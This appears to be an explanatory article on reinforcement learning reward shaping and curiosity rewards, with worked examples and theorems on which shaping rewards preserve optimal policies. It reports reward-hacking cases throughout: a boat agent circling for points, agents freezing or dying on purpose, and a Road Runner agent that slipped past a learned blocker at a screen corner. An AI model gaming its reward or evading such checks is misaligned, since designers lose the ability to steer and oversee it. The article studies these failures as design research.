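where o is the observation, a is the action and g also works in logarithms. For a coin, the expected error before and after an update is about the same, so the reward averages roughly zero.

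Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least proportional to the information the model has gained, and is zero when the model has gained none. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound is weaker than that, because it still allows a large reward for a small gain. The logarithm also means that each halving of the error gives the same reward, even when the error is already tiny, so an agent could in principle keep getting reward from something it predicts almost perfectly.

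In a test with handwritten digits, LPM's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps for both predictable and random images, while an AMA took about 400. Hou and colleagues then measured how many of a 3D maze's 2,176 states each agent visited. LPM visited 1,434 when a wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when random photographs appeared whenever the agent stood idle, more than any other agent in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards unfamiliar observations did slightly better. LPM did best in four of six Atari settings.

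Azar and colleagues' own method, NDIGO, rewards an observation for how much it improves a forecast of the future. With forecasts only one step ahead, the agent watched the drifting object for 356 steps out of 400. Knowing where a drifting object is now always helps to predict where it will be next, so each glance provides new information, although the agent never learns anything lasting about the object. Forecasting four steps ahead fixed this, because the object's current position is less useful for predicting where it will be that far ahead. The agent then watched the still object for 300 steps and the jumping one for 1.4.

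### Estimating how much error will remain

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader measure of progress: the total fall in error, after each training step, over every observation the agent has made so far. The agent therefore also gets credit when learning from one observation improves its predictions of others. Calculating this directly would require retesting the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

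Over a complete run, however, most of the terms cancel, and the total improvement on each observation is its first error minus its last, as with the learnable toy in the earlier example. Each visit should therefore earn its current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. (This is exact only if future rewards count as much as immediate ones.) Since nobody knows the final error in advance, a second network called the critic, φ, estimates it:

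r = E − φ(s, a).

Here E is the current error and φ is an estimate of the error, whereas in the intrinsic curiosity module φ is the list of features. The reward is the original error-seeking reward if φ is always zero, and one-step learning progress if φ is the error after one more training step.

The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than learning its picture. Its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The model's error on learnable cells fell below 3.0 at step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for the better version of RND and 34,400 for one-step progress.

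If the critic's estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the agent keeps visiting, which gives the critic the data it needs to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high for a learnable cell is harder to correct. Bhaskara and Wang replace negative rewards with zero, so the agent has no reason to return, and the critic must rely on random moves or on what it learns from similar cells. Something that takes a long time to learn could therefore look like noise. Bhaskara and Wang have also tested the method on only one small grid, and they leave Atari and Doom to future work.

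### Can an agent profit from forgetting?

An agent rewarded for learning progress could keep earning reward forever if its model forgets. Suppose the model can remember only one of two toys. Practising with a toy cuts the error on it from 0.8 to 0.2, but raises the error on the other toy back to 0.8. A one-step progress reward gives 0.6 for each practice and no penalty for the forgetting, since it is based only on the error for the toy in use. The agent can therefore switch toys on every step and earn 0.6 each time, for a discounted return of 6 with γ = 0.9. If the model could remember both toys, the agent would earn 0.6 from each of them only once.

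Bhaskara and Wang's total over the whole history penalises forgetting, but not enough, because it counts every visit separately. On the agent's second visit to the first toy, two recorded visits improve by 0.6 each and one visit to the other toy gets worse by 0.6, so the net reward is 0.6. Switching between toys then gives a reward of 0.6 on every other step. Counting each toy only once would limit the agent's total reward to 0.6. The working version with the critic rewards switching more often than the total it comes from. Once the critic has learned that the error after practice is 0.2, every return to a forgotten toy gives a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

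LPM could penalize forgetting if its second network retained the earlier low error on the first toy. The agent would then get a negative reward when it returned to that toy and the error was high again. But that network trains on only the last 100 or so errors, so it might have lost that information too. LPM's main protection is that its model trains on stored past observations, which makes forgetting less likely.

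None of these experiments tested whether agents forget and relearn in a cycle, so it is unclear how often this happens. A designer could check by regularly testing the model on a fixed set of old observations. If the agent keeps earning learning-progress rewards while the error on that set stays the same, the rewards probably come from relearning or from noise.

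## How do hand-written shaping rewards produce circling, freezing and early exits?

An agent circles when it can earn a shaping reward for making progress, undo that progress without penalty and then earn the reward again. It freezes when moving risks more reward than it could gain, and it ends its episode early when continuing would lose more reward than dying. Simple arithmetic shows whether each behaviour is the best policy under the written reward or only a local optimum.

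### Earning the same progress twice

Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for each step towards a goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 points for arriving, which ends the episode. From one step away, arriving earns 1 + 10 = 11. The agent could instead step back for nothing, step forward again for 1 point, and repeat this forever. With γ = 0.99, that is worth

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7.

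The arrival reward would have to be almost 49 points to compete. The result also depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | Arriving now | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 499.7 |

The two options are equally good when γ is about 0.956. If a designer raises γ above that, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, the loop becomes the better choice.

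The agent can fall into the endless loop without planning it. With γ = 0.99, stepping back once and then going to the goal is worth 0.99 × (1 + 0.99 × 11) = 11.77, more than the 11 for going straight there. A time limit would not fix this, because the best policy would be to step back and forth until just before the limit and then reach the goal.

Taking away 1 point for each step back does fix it. Stepping back and forth forever is then worth about −0.5, so the agent goes to the goal. (A theorem in the next section gives the general form of reward that removes profitable loops.)

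### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres further away, so the agent earns rewards for half the lap and no penalty for the other half.

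The bicycle's physics also contributed to the circling. Randløv and Alstrøm write that circles of a certain radius are "physically very stable" on a bicycle, so the agent may have found them easier to ride than a straight line. They say that the reward favoured circling, but they do not claim that circling earned the highest possible reward.

Later accounts have changed the story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that earned infinite reward by riding in small circles near the goal. The original circles were large and went around the start, and the bicycle was a computer simulation, as Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The total reward is infinite only without discounting.

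*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that does penalise riding away from the goal. One term is 1.5 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the bicycle's direction of travel and the direction of the goal. This term is positive on the way towards the goal and negative on the way back, so it cancels out over a circle ridden at constant speed. But it does not depend on speed, so a bicycle that approached at 1 metre per second and retreated at 2 would spend two thirds of its time gaining points and one third losing them, for an average of 0.5 points per step. That loop is unlikely to be the best policy, because another term gives up to 6 points per step for being close to the goal.

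The soccer case comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). As Forbes and colleagues retell it, a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. They give no numbers, but the same calculation applies. If each touch earned 0.1 and the robot could touch the ball on every second step, vibrating forever would earn a discounted return of about 5 with γ = 0.99, more than a single reward of 1 for scoring a goal.

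OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

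Accounts of OpenAI's agent also differ. Forbes and colleagues say that it repeatedly crashed into obstacles, but they don't mention the targets that gave it points. DeepMind (2020) says that a shaping reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. According to OpenAI, however, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. This difference affects the remedy, because a designer can remove an added reward and still have a task reward, but removing the score would have left OpenAI's agent with no reward to learn from.

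### The same mistake in navigation

*OVRL-V2* (2023) reports a less obvious loop in agents that navigate to a goal inside a building. An earlier reward that the researchers tested gave agents points for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain radius of it. The researchers saw an agent repeatedly enter the radius facing away from the goal, turn towards it to earn points, leave, and turn around outside without losing points.

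The reward also had a term for getting closer to the goal, but this did not prevent the loop, because the gains from approaching the goal cancel the losses from moving away. If each visit allowed a quarter turn, the agent would earn π/2 ≈ 1.57 points per visit, with angles in radians. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, it would lose only 0.2 points over a 20-step loop.

Rewarding each place only once limits how much an agent can gain by revisiting it. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), agents moved between street-level panoramas and received early rewards within 200 metres of the goal. These rose from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived. To stop agents from collecting early rewards around the goal, the designers gave each one only once per panorama, and only if the agent was getting closer.

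An agent could still collect slightly more reward by taking a longer route. Suppose the panoramas are 10 metres apart. A straight approach passes nine of them between 200 and 100 metres, which together give 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the goal reward. A winding route that keeps getting closer may pass more of them, but the agent cannot keep collecting rewards this way indefinitely.

### Why standing still can be the best choice

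Suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal worth 1 point. It loses 1 point for each collision and nothing for waiting, and γ is 0.99. While it is still learning, it collides on 20% of its steps. If collisions do not slow it down, then after discounting, the goal is worth 0.91 and the expected collision penalties total 1.91, so the trip is worth −1. The robot does better by standing still, which is worth 0.

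If practice cut collisions to 2% of steps, the penalties would subtract only 0.19, and the trip would be worth 0.72. The trip breaks even at a collision rate of about 9.6%. Freezing is therefore a local optimum if the robot could learn to collide less often than that, and optimal if its surroundings are too crowded for it ever to do so. In either case, the robot may stay frozen, because it gets no practice at steering once it has stopped moving.

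A bonus for staying upright can have the same effect without a collision penalty, because a fall can end the bonus. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* gives 10 points per step for being "alive" plus 6e^(−d) points, where d is the distance to the goal. If distances are in metres, a bicycle three metres away earns 10.3 points per step from these two terms, and one at the goal earns 16. With γ = 0.99, staying upright three metres away forever is worth about 1,030, and staying at the goal is worth 1,600.

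If a fall ends the episode, the bicycle should therefore try to reach the goal only if it has at least a 64% chance of getting there. Without the bonus, the two values would be 30 and 600, and a 5% chance would be enough. (This ignores the other reward terms and the length of the trip. It shows how the weights affect the choice, not that the bicycle froze.)

Agents have frozen in simulations of human walking. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of competition solutions, reports that one team's agents were "satisfied with standing still" because the original reward had a very low penalty for not moving. Moving at the right speed earned 10 points. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing still would earn slightly less than zero.

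Suppose the original penalty for standing still was 1.5, which would just reach the cap when multiplied by 8. Standing still earned 8.5 points per step, or a discounted total of 850 with γ = 0.99. Walking perfectly was worth 1,000. But if a fall ended the episode, an agent that walked at the right speed and fell more often than about once every 560 steps would earn less than one that stood still. With the penalty multiplied by 8, standing still was worth −200, so even a clumsy walker could do better.

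*Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports a similar problem with a simulated body. Early in training, the agents "refused to move", so the designers added a bonus for pelvis speed.

### When ending the episode pays

Penalising an agent for standing still can lead it to end the episode early. If standing still scores −2 points per step and falling ends the episode without a large penalty, an agent that cannot yet walk does better to fall over immediately. Walking would score far more, but the agent has to learn it first.

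The same can happen with any penalty per step. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) describes a navigation reward that subtracts 0.01 per step to discourage unnecessary actions. To see when such a penalty makes dying worthwhile, suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point, that the agent can die in a single step with no further penalty, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| Steps to the goal | Discounted goal reward | Discounted step costs | Value of going to the goal | Value of dying now |
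|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.26 | −0.01 |

Dying is the best policy if the goal is more than 70 steps away. If the goal is closer, dying is only a local optimum, but an agent that has never reached the goal has experienced only the penalty for each step.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* starts training with an extra reward for getting closer to the goal and gradually reduces it to zero, so that only the step penalty and a large reward for success remain. The extra reward is meant to teach the agent early on that success is worth the step penalties.

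A large enough penalty for dying also helps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step forever adds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point, so an agent that can't reach the goal still does better by dying if the penalty for dying is 0.5. It does better by staying alive if that penalty is more than about 1. In Randløv's account of the bicycle balancing task, the agent was only punished for falling. Because there was no penalty per step, delaying a fall always improved its return, and it learned to balance after about 500 falls on average. But if moving is dangerous, a large penalty for dying can bring back freezing.

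Agents can learn to die on purpose even without a step cost, if dying lets them earn the same rewards again. In the video game Road Runner, agents have learned to get killed near the end of the first level so that they can replay it and collect more points. In 2017, researchers trained a neural network on human decisions to block the actions that led to these deaths, but the agent found a corner of the screen where the network failed to stop it.

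### Does more training help?

More training can get an agent out of a local optimum, but if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, more training makes the agent better at collecting that reward. In the example with 1 point per step towards the goal, an agent may first learn that arriving from one step away is worth 11. It then learns that being two steps away is worth 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89, so stepping back is worth 0.99 × 11.89 = 11.77. Because this is more than 11, the agent stops going to the goal. A designer who ended training earlier could have concluded that the reward worked.

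The boat seems to be a case of this kind. OpenAI reports that the agent scored higher in the lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally. Staying in the lagoon may not have been the best possible strategy, but further training on the same score would have given the agent no reason to return to the course.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* separates the reward an agent observes from the true reward its designers care about. It proves that an agent maximising the observed reward can do almost as badly as possible on the true one, even in environments where it can never get permanently stuck. The agent learns the reward of a place only by going there, so if the observed reward is misleadingly high, its experience elsewhere won't correct it.

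The skeleton that stood still was probably in a local optimum, since walking well earned more than standing even under the original reward. The team succeeded by changing the reward rather than training for longer, so we can't tell from this whether more training would have been enough.

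## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A shaping reward cannot change which policy is best if it equals the discounted change in a score attached to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), and applying their result requires no knowledge of the environment. Researchers have since extended it to episodes that end and to most curiosity rewards. The result does not guarantee that an agent learns quickly, and agents trained with rewards proven to leave the best policy unchanged have failed to learn their task.

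### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell call the score a potential, Φ. The designer can choose any Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal. For moving from state s to state s', the agent then receives

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

According to the theorem, every policy that is optimal with this reward added is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof is short because most of the terms cancel. Over three steps from a starting state s₀, the discounted shaping reward is

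[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run continues forever and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect where it started, so every policy collects the same total, and its value changes by the same amount:

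V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Subtracting the same number from every policy's value leaves their order unchanged, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the paper that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal, with γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance. Arriving earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = 1. Stepping away earns 0.99 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.98, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.01. A round trip is therefore worth −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.0199, and repeating it forever is worth 0.0199/(1 − 0.99²) = 1, compared with 49.7 under the one-sided progress bonus described earlier. Standing still earns 0.01 per step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. All three choices collect the same total shaping reward, so the best choice depends only on the task reward. If arriving also gives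 10 points, it is worth 11 and the other two are worth 1.

Leaving γ out of the shaping formula can change the best policy. Suppose an agent can wait at a waypoint next to the goal. The waypoint has a potential of 10, and the goal has a potential of 0 and a task reward of 1. If the shaping reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), waiting forever earns 0 and stepping to the goal earns 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent stays. If the shaping reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, waiting earns −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10. Stepping to the goal still earns −9, so the agent goes to the goal.

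The theorem does not determine which Φ will speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggest approximating V*, the value of each state under the best policy. If Φ equals V*, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent does not have to work out consequences many steps ahead. They tested a rough approximation in a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step had a reward of −1, so they estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

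### Could any other bonus be safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. To see why, suppose two routes of equal length join the same two places. A potential-based reward gives the same total on both, because the total depends only on where a route starts and finishes. Now suppose some other bonus gives 0.1 more on the left route. In an environment where the right route brings 0.05 more task reward, the right route is best, but the bonus makes the agent go left.

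Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the earlier waypoint grid, a bonus of 0.09 per step made the robot wait forever. If the designer cuts the bonus to 0.07, waiting forever is worth 0.07/(1 − 0.9) = 0.7, less than the 0.729 for walking on, so the robot goes to the goal. But if γ then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, waiting is worth 1.4 and walking on 0.86, so the robot waits forever again. The designer therefore needs to know the map, the task reward and the discount factor to tell whether a smaller bonus is safe.

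*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every reward change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. This set includes more than potential-based rewards, but a designer needs to know the task to use it. The main practical advantage of potential-based rewards is that they preserve the optimal policies even when the designer doesn't know the task.

### When the episode ends

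In a run that ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent finishes and therefore on its actions. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* how this can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent starts at a potential of 0 and can end the episode after one step in either of two places. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the first place and 990 for the second. The agent wrongly chooses the second place whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

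Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The final step then cancels the agent's accumulated potential, so shaping again adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that continues past it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back to the states just before the end.

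Researchers disagree about whether the potential should also be set to zero when a time limit cuts an episode off. Müller and Kudenko (2025) set it to zero in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential at a limit of 324 steps because the agent has not reached a true end of the task. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most 0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04 times the largest potential, which is usually too small to matter. With a limit of 20 steps, it could be as much as 0.82 times the largest potential, and the choice could change the best policy.

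### Advice about actions, and where learning starts

A designer may want to recommend actions rather than states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the formula to potentials that depend on the state and the action, F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). The learned value of each action is then its true value minus its own potential, so the subtraction no longer affects all actions equally. Suppose the true values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.9, and the designer recommends the first by giving it a potential of 0.3 and the second a potential of 0. The learned values are 0.7 and 0.9, so the agent picks the second action. To keep the best policy unchanged, the agent must add each action's potential back to its learned value before choosing.

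A later method was meant to turn any hand-written reward into advice of this kind. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and co-authors proved in 2022 that the method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of a run, and that later actions may be suboptimal. Behboudian's group proposed a replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero during training.

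Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that shaping with a potential that depends only on the state has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. For example, if the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a Q-learner with shaping that starts with a table of zeros makes the same updates as one without shaping whose entries start at −1 for states one step from the goal, −2 for states two steps away, and so on. This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial guess that the agent corrects with experience.

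How useful a potential is depends on the agent's starting values. Müller and Kudenko gave agents the ideal potential, V*, in a 25-by-25 grid, so every best move earned a shaped reward of 0 and every other move earned less. When all entries in the agent's value table started at 1, even a best move lowered its entry, so the agent had to try the alternatives first. When they started at −1, some poor moves raised their entries, and the agent repeated whichever of those it happened to try. Neither agent learned the task within 100,000 steps. An agent that started from 0 learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable. Müller and Kudenko report that a starting value of 0.01 solved this problem, though they probably used −0.01, since their argument requires a value slightly below zero.

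Changing the starting values of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential instead. Adding a constant c to the potential lowers the reward for every ordinary step by c(1 − γ). In the example of the agent one step from the goal, adding 1 reduces the reward for standing still from 0.01 to 0. But the final potential has to stay at zero, so the last step loses the full c, and the shaping reward for arriving falls from 1 to 0. Every completed episode loses the same total, c, so the best policy is unchanged. While it is learning, however, an agent may rush towards every ending or avoid them all, including the goal.

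### Making curiosity repay its rewards

Curiosity rewards do not normally meet the theorem's conditions. The same move can earn a lot on one visit and little on the next, because the reward depends on what the agent has already seen. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential, whereas novelty fades and predictive models improve during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials that change over time can also be safe. The more basic problem is that a curiosity reward is never cancelled by a later penalty. Two recent exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, have no guarantee for this reason, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026).

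Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to take it back. Let U_t be the total discounted intrinsic reward that the agent will receive from step t until the end of the episode. Then the reward at step t is

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1},

which has the potential-based form if the potential is −U_t. The theorem still does not apply, because U_t depends on what the agent does next. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), removes this dependence by charging the agent for all its intrinsic reward on the last step.

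For example, suppose an episode lasts three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives curiosity rewards of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps. On the last step, PBIM subtracts 1/0.9² + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, the rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and the subtracted amount is worth 0.9² × 1.79 = 1.45, so the total is zero.

In the proof, an agent is partway through an episode. A later deduction cancels each intrinsic reward it earns from then on. The only shaping left is the deductions for rewards it has already received, which its next action can't change. The shaping total is therefore the same for every action, and the actions differ only in task reward.

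To leave the best policy unchanged, a shaping reward must not depend on the agent's later actions. Curiosity rewards based on prediction error or random network distillation (RND) meet this condition, since the agent can calculate them as soon as it has moved. Most empowerment rewards do not, because the reward for a state depends partly on what the agent does afterward.

Forbes and colleagues later extended PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to offset each bonus with a penalty. GRM requires only that every bonus is offset exactly once, and never before the agent receives it. In the version they tested, the penalty comes D steps after the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner. With D = 1 and γ = 0.995, a bonus of 0.02 leads to a penalty of 0.0201 on the next step. With D = 0, the bonus and penalty cancel immediately, leaving no bonus.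 If the delay is longer than the episode, GRM reduces to PBIM. They also prove that every optimality-preserving potential-based reward is equivalent to some form of GRM.

A bonus that is later deducted in full can still help, because the agent explores in pursuit of the bonus until it learns that the deduction cancels it. The benefit depends on how long this takes. If the agent learns about the deduction before it has found the goal, the bonus stops encouraging exploration, and if it learns too late, it may still be pursuing the bonus when training ends.

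### When a novelty bonus makes stalling worthwhile

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods with a simple novelty bonus, α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current state during the episode. An agent can collect this bonus by stalling, for example by turning left and right on the same tile. If it has visited the tile n times, counting the present step, and the goal is worth 1, then waiting t steps before going on is better than going on at once when

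1 − γᵗ < Σ αγᵏ/(n + k + 1), summed over k = 0, …, t − 1.

The left side is the reward lost by reaching the goal later, and the right side is the extra bonus. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step on a first visit loses 1 − 0.995 = 0.005 and gains 0.02/2 = 0.01, so the agent should wait. A second step of waiting gains about 0.0067, so it is also worthwhile. A third gains 0.005, which only equals the loss.

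The bonus therefore makes the agent pause on many tiles along its route, whereas a waypoint bonus can trap it on one tile forever. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent would lose 0.01 and gain only 0.0025 by waiting one step, so the best policy would not include these pauses.

### DoorKey

The test environment, DoorKey, is an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, sees at most a seven-by-seven area in front of it, and has 640 steps per episode. Forbes and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training neural-network policies. The "normalised" methods first subtract the average bonus from each reward, so that the early part of an episode is not overvalued merely because the bonuses are deducted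 later.

The table shows the average number of steps per episode near the end of training. Values near 635 mean the agent almost never reached the goal.

| Intrinsic reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain novelty bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
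| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |

With the plain bonus, the agent took about 24 extra steps per episode where stalling was worthwhile and almost none where it was not, as the inequality predicts. In the two settings with γ = 0.995, the agent needed some bonus to learn the task at all, and the better GRM variants provided one without causing the delay. With α = 0.02, the agent settled on its final policy after 1.2 to 1.5 million steps using GRM with D = 10, compared with 2.9 million using the plain bonus.

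The table also shows that preserving the optimal policies doesn't guarantee good results in a particular training run. All six converted rewards have the same optimal policies as the task reward, yet normalised PBIM still took about 51 steps, and two variants failed completely in at least one setting. Forbes and colleagues suggest that PBIM without normalisation teaches the agent to avoid the later parts of an episode because the charge arrives there, even though the goal is there too.

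Their explanation for the failure with D = 1 is less convincing. When successive bonuses are about equal, each step adds slightly less than is subtracted for the step before, so the agent loses a little reward wherever the bonus is high. They argue that this matters more when γ is high. But the loss per step is 0.5% of the bonus with γ = 0.995, compared with 1% with γ = 0.99, and the same variant succeeded with γ = 0.995 and a slightly larger bonus. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, so the differences in which variants failed may be due to chance.

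### Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues also tested whether their conversions could stop a useless bonus from doing harm. In Cliff Walking, an agent must get from the bottom-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 100 for stepping on the cliff and 1 for every other step. The shortest route takes 13 steps along the edge and scores 88. The agents trained with ordinary Q-learning for 5,000 episodes, with a bonus from RND.

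The agent without a bonus found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. The agent with plain RND needed about 4,000 episodes to reach a similar score, and its final route was longer than necessary. Agents using the three normalised conversions learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus. In the final tests, only the agent without a bonus and the two GRM agents with D = 1 took the shortest route in all ten runs. The agent using GRM with D = 10 and no normalisation took the longest to reach the goal, although this method had been among the best in DoorKey. The best delay therefore depends on the environment, and Forbes and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing it.

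They then widened the grid to 50 columns, expecting the agent to need a bonus to find the goal, but the agent with no bonus scored about 48 out of a possible 49. Four of the converted versions scored about the same, and the remaining agents took at most about one extra step. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether the conversions help when exploration is hard.

### A harder test, and a bonus that needs no repayment

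Montezuma's Revenge, the video game in which RND had done well, is a harder test. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that none of the earlier methods with a guarantee outperformed plain RND there. PBIM never scored a point. Its final penalty grows exponentially with the length of the episode, because PBIM divides each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the first of 2,000 steps would become a penalty of about 530 million on the last.

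GRM with D = 1 avoided this explosion but still scored significantly lower than RND. PIES, which Forbes and colleagues set to remove the bonus by halfway through training, did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep collecting the game's own rewards.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) lets the agent keep most of its intrinsic reward. It separately estimates the task reward and the intrinsic reward that will follow each action. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers its intrinsic reward just enough to keep its combined value below the policy's. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises its intrinsic reward where necessary to make its combined value at least as high as the policy's. If the combined value already meets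 the relevant condition, ADOPS leaves the intrinsic reward unchanged.

Suppose continuing towards the goal has a task value of 1 and an intrinsic value of 0.3, while stalling has a task value of 0.995. If stalling has an intrinsic value of 0.302, the combined values are 1.3 for continuing and 1.297 for stalling, so no correction is needed. If stalling has an intrinsic value of 0.31, its combined value is 1.305, which is 0.005 higher than that of continuing, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.005.

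Under ADOPS, some actions can bring more total intrinsic reward than others, which a potential-based reward never allows. This does not contradict the 1999 converse, which applies to fixed bonuses that have to be safe in every environment. ADOPS instead bases its correction on estimated values for the particular environment. The method also doesn't require episodes to end or rewards to be independent of later actions. But the proof assumes that the learner never settles on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. It also assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent doesn't have before it finds any task reward.

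Forbes and colleagues therefore tested ADOPES, a version that introduces the correction gradually as the estimates improve. It scored significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038), and all the ADOPS versions beat the earlier methods that guarantee an unchanged best policy. They ran most methods 20 times, GRM ten times and each version of PBIM once. The evidence that ADOPES improves on RND is thus moderate and comes from a single game.

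### What the guarantee leaves out

The original theorem concerns the policy an agent would follow after learning everything it could. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", meaning that it identifies the policy learning should reach but not how long that takes. A bad potential can make the agent explore the wrong places and slow its learning by any amount.

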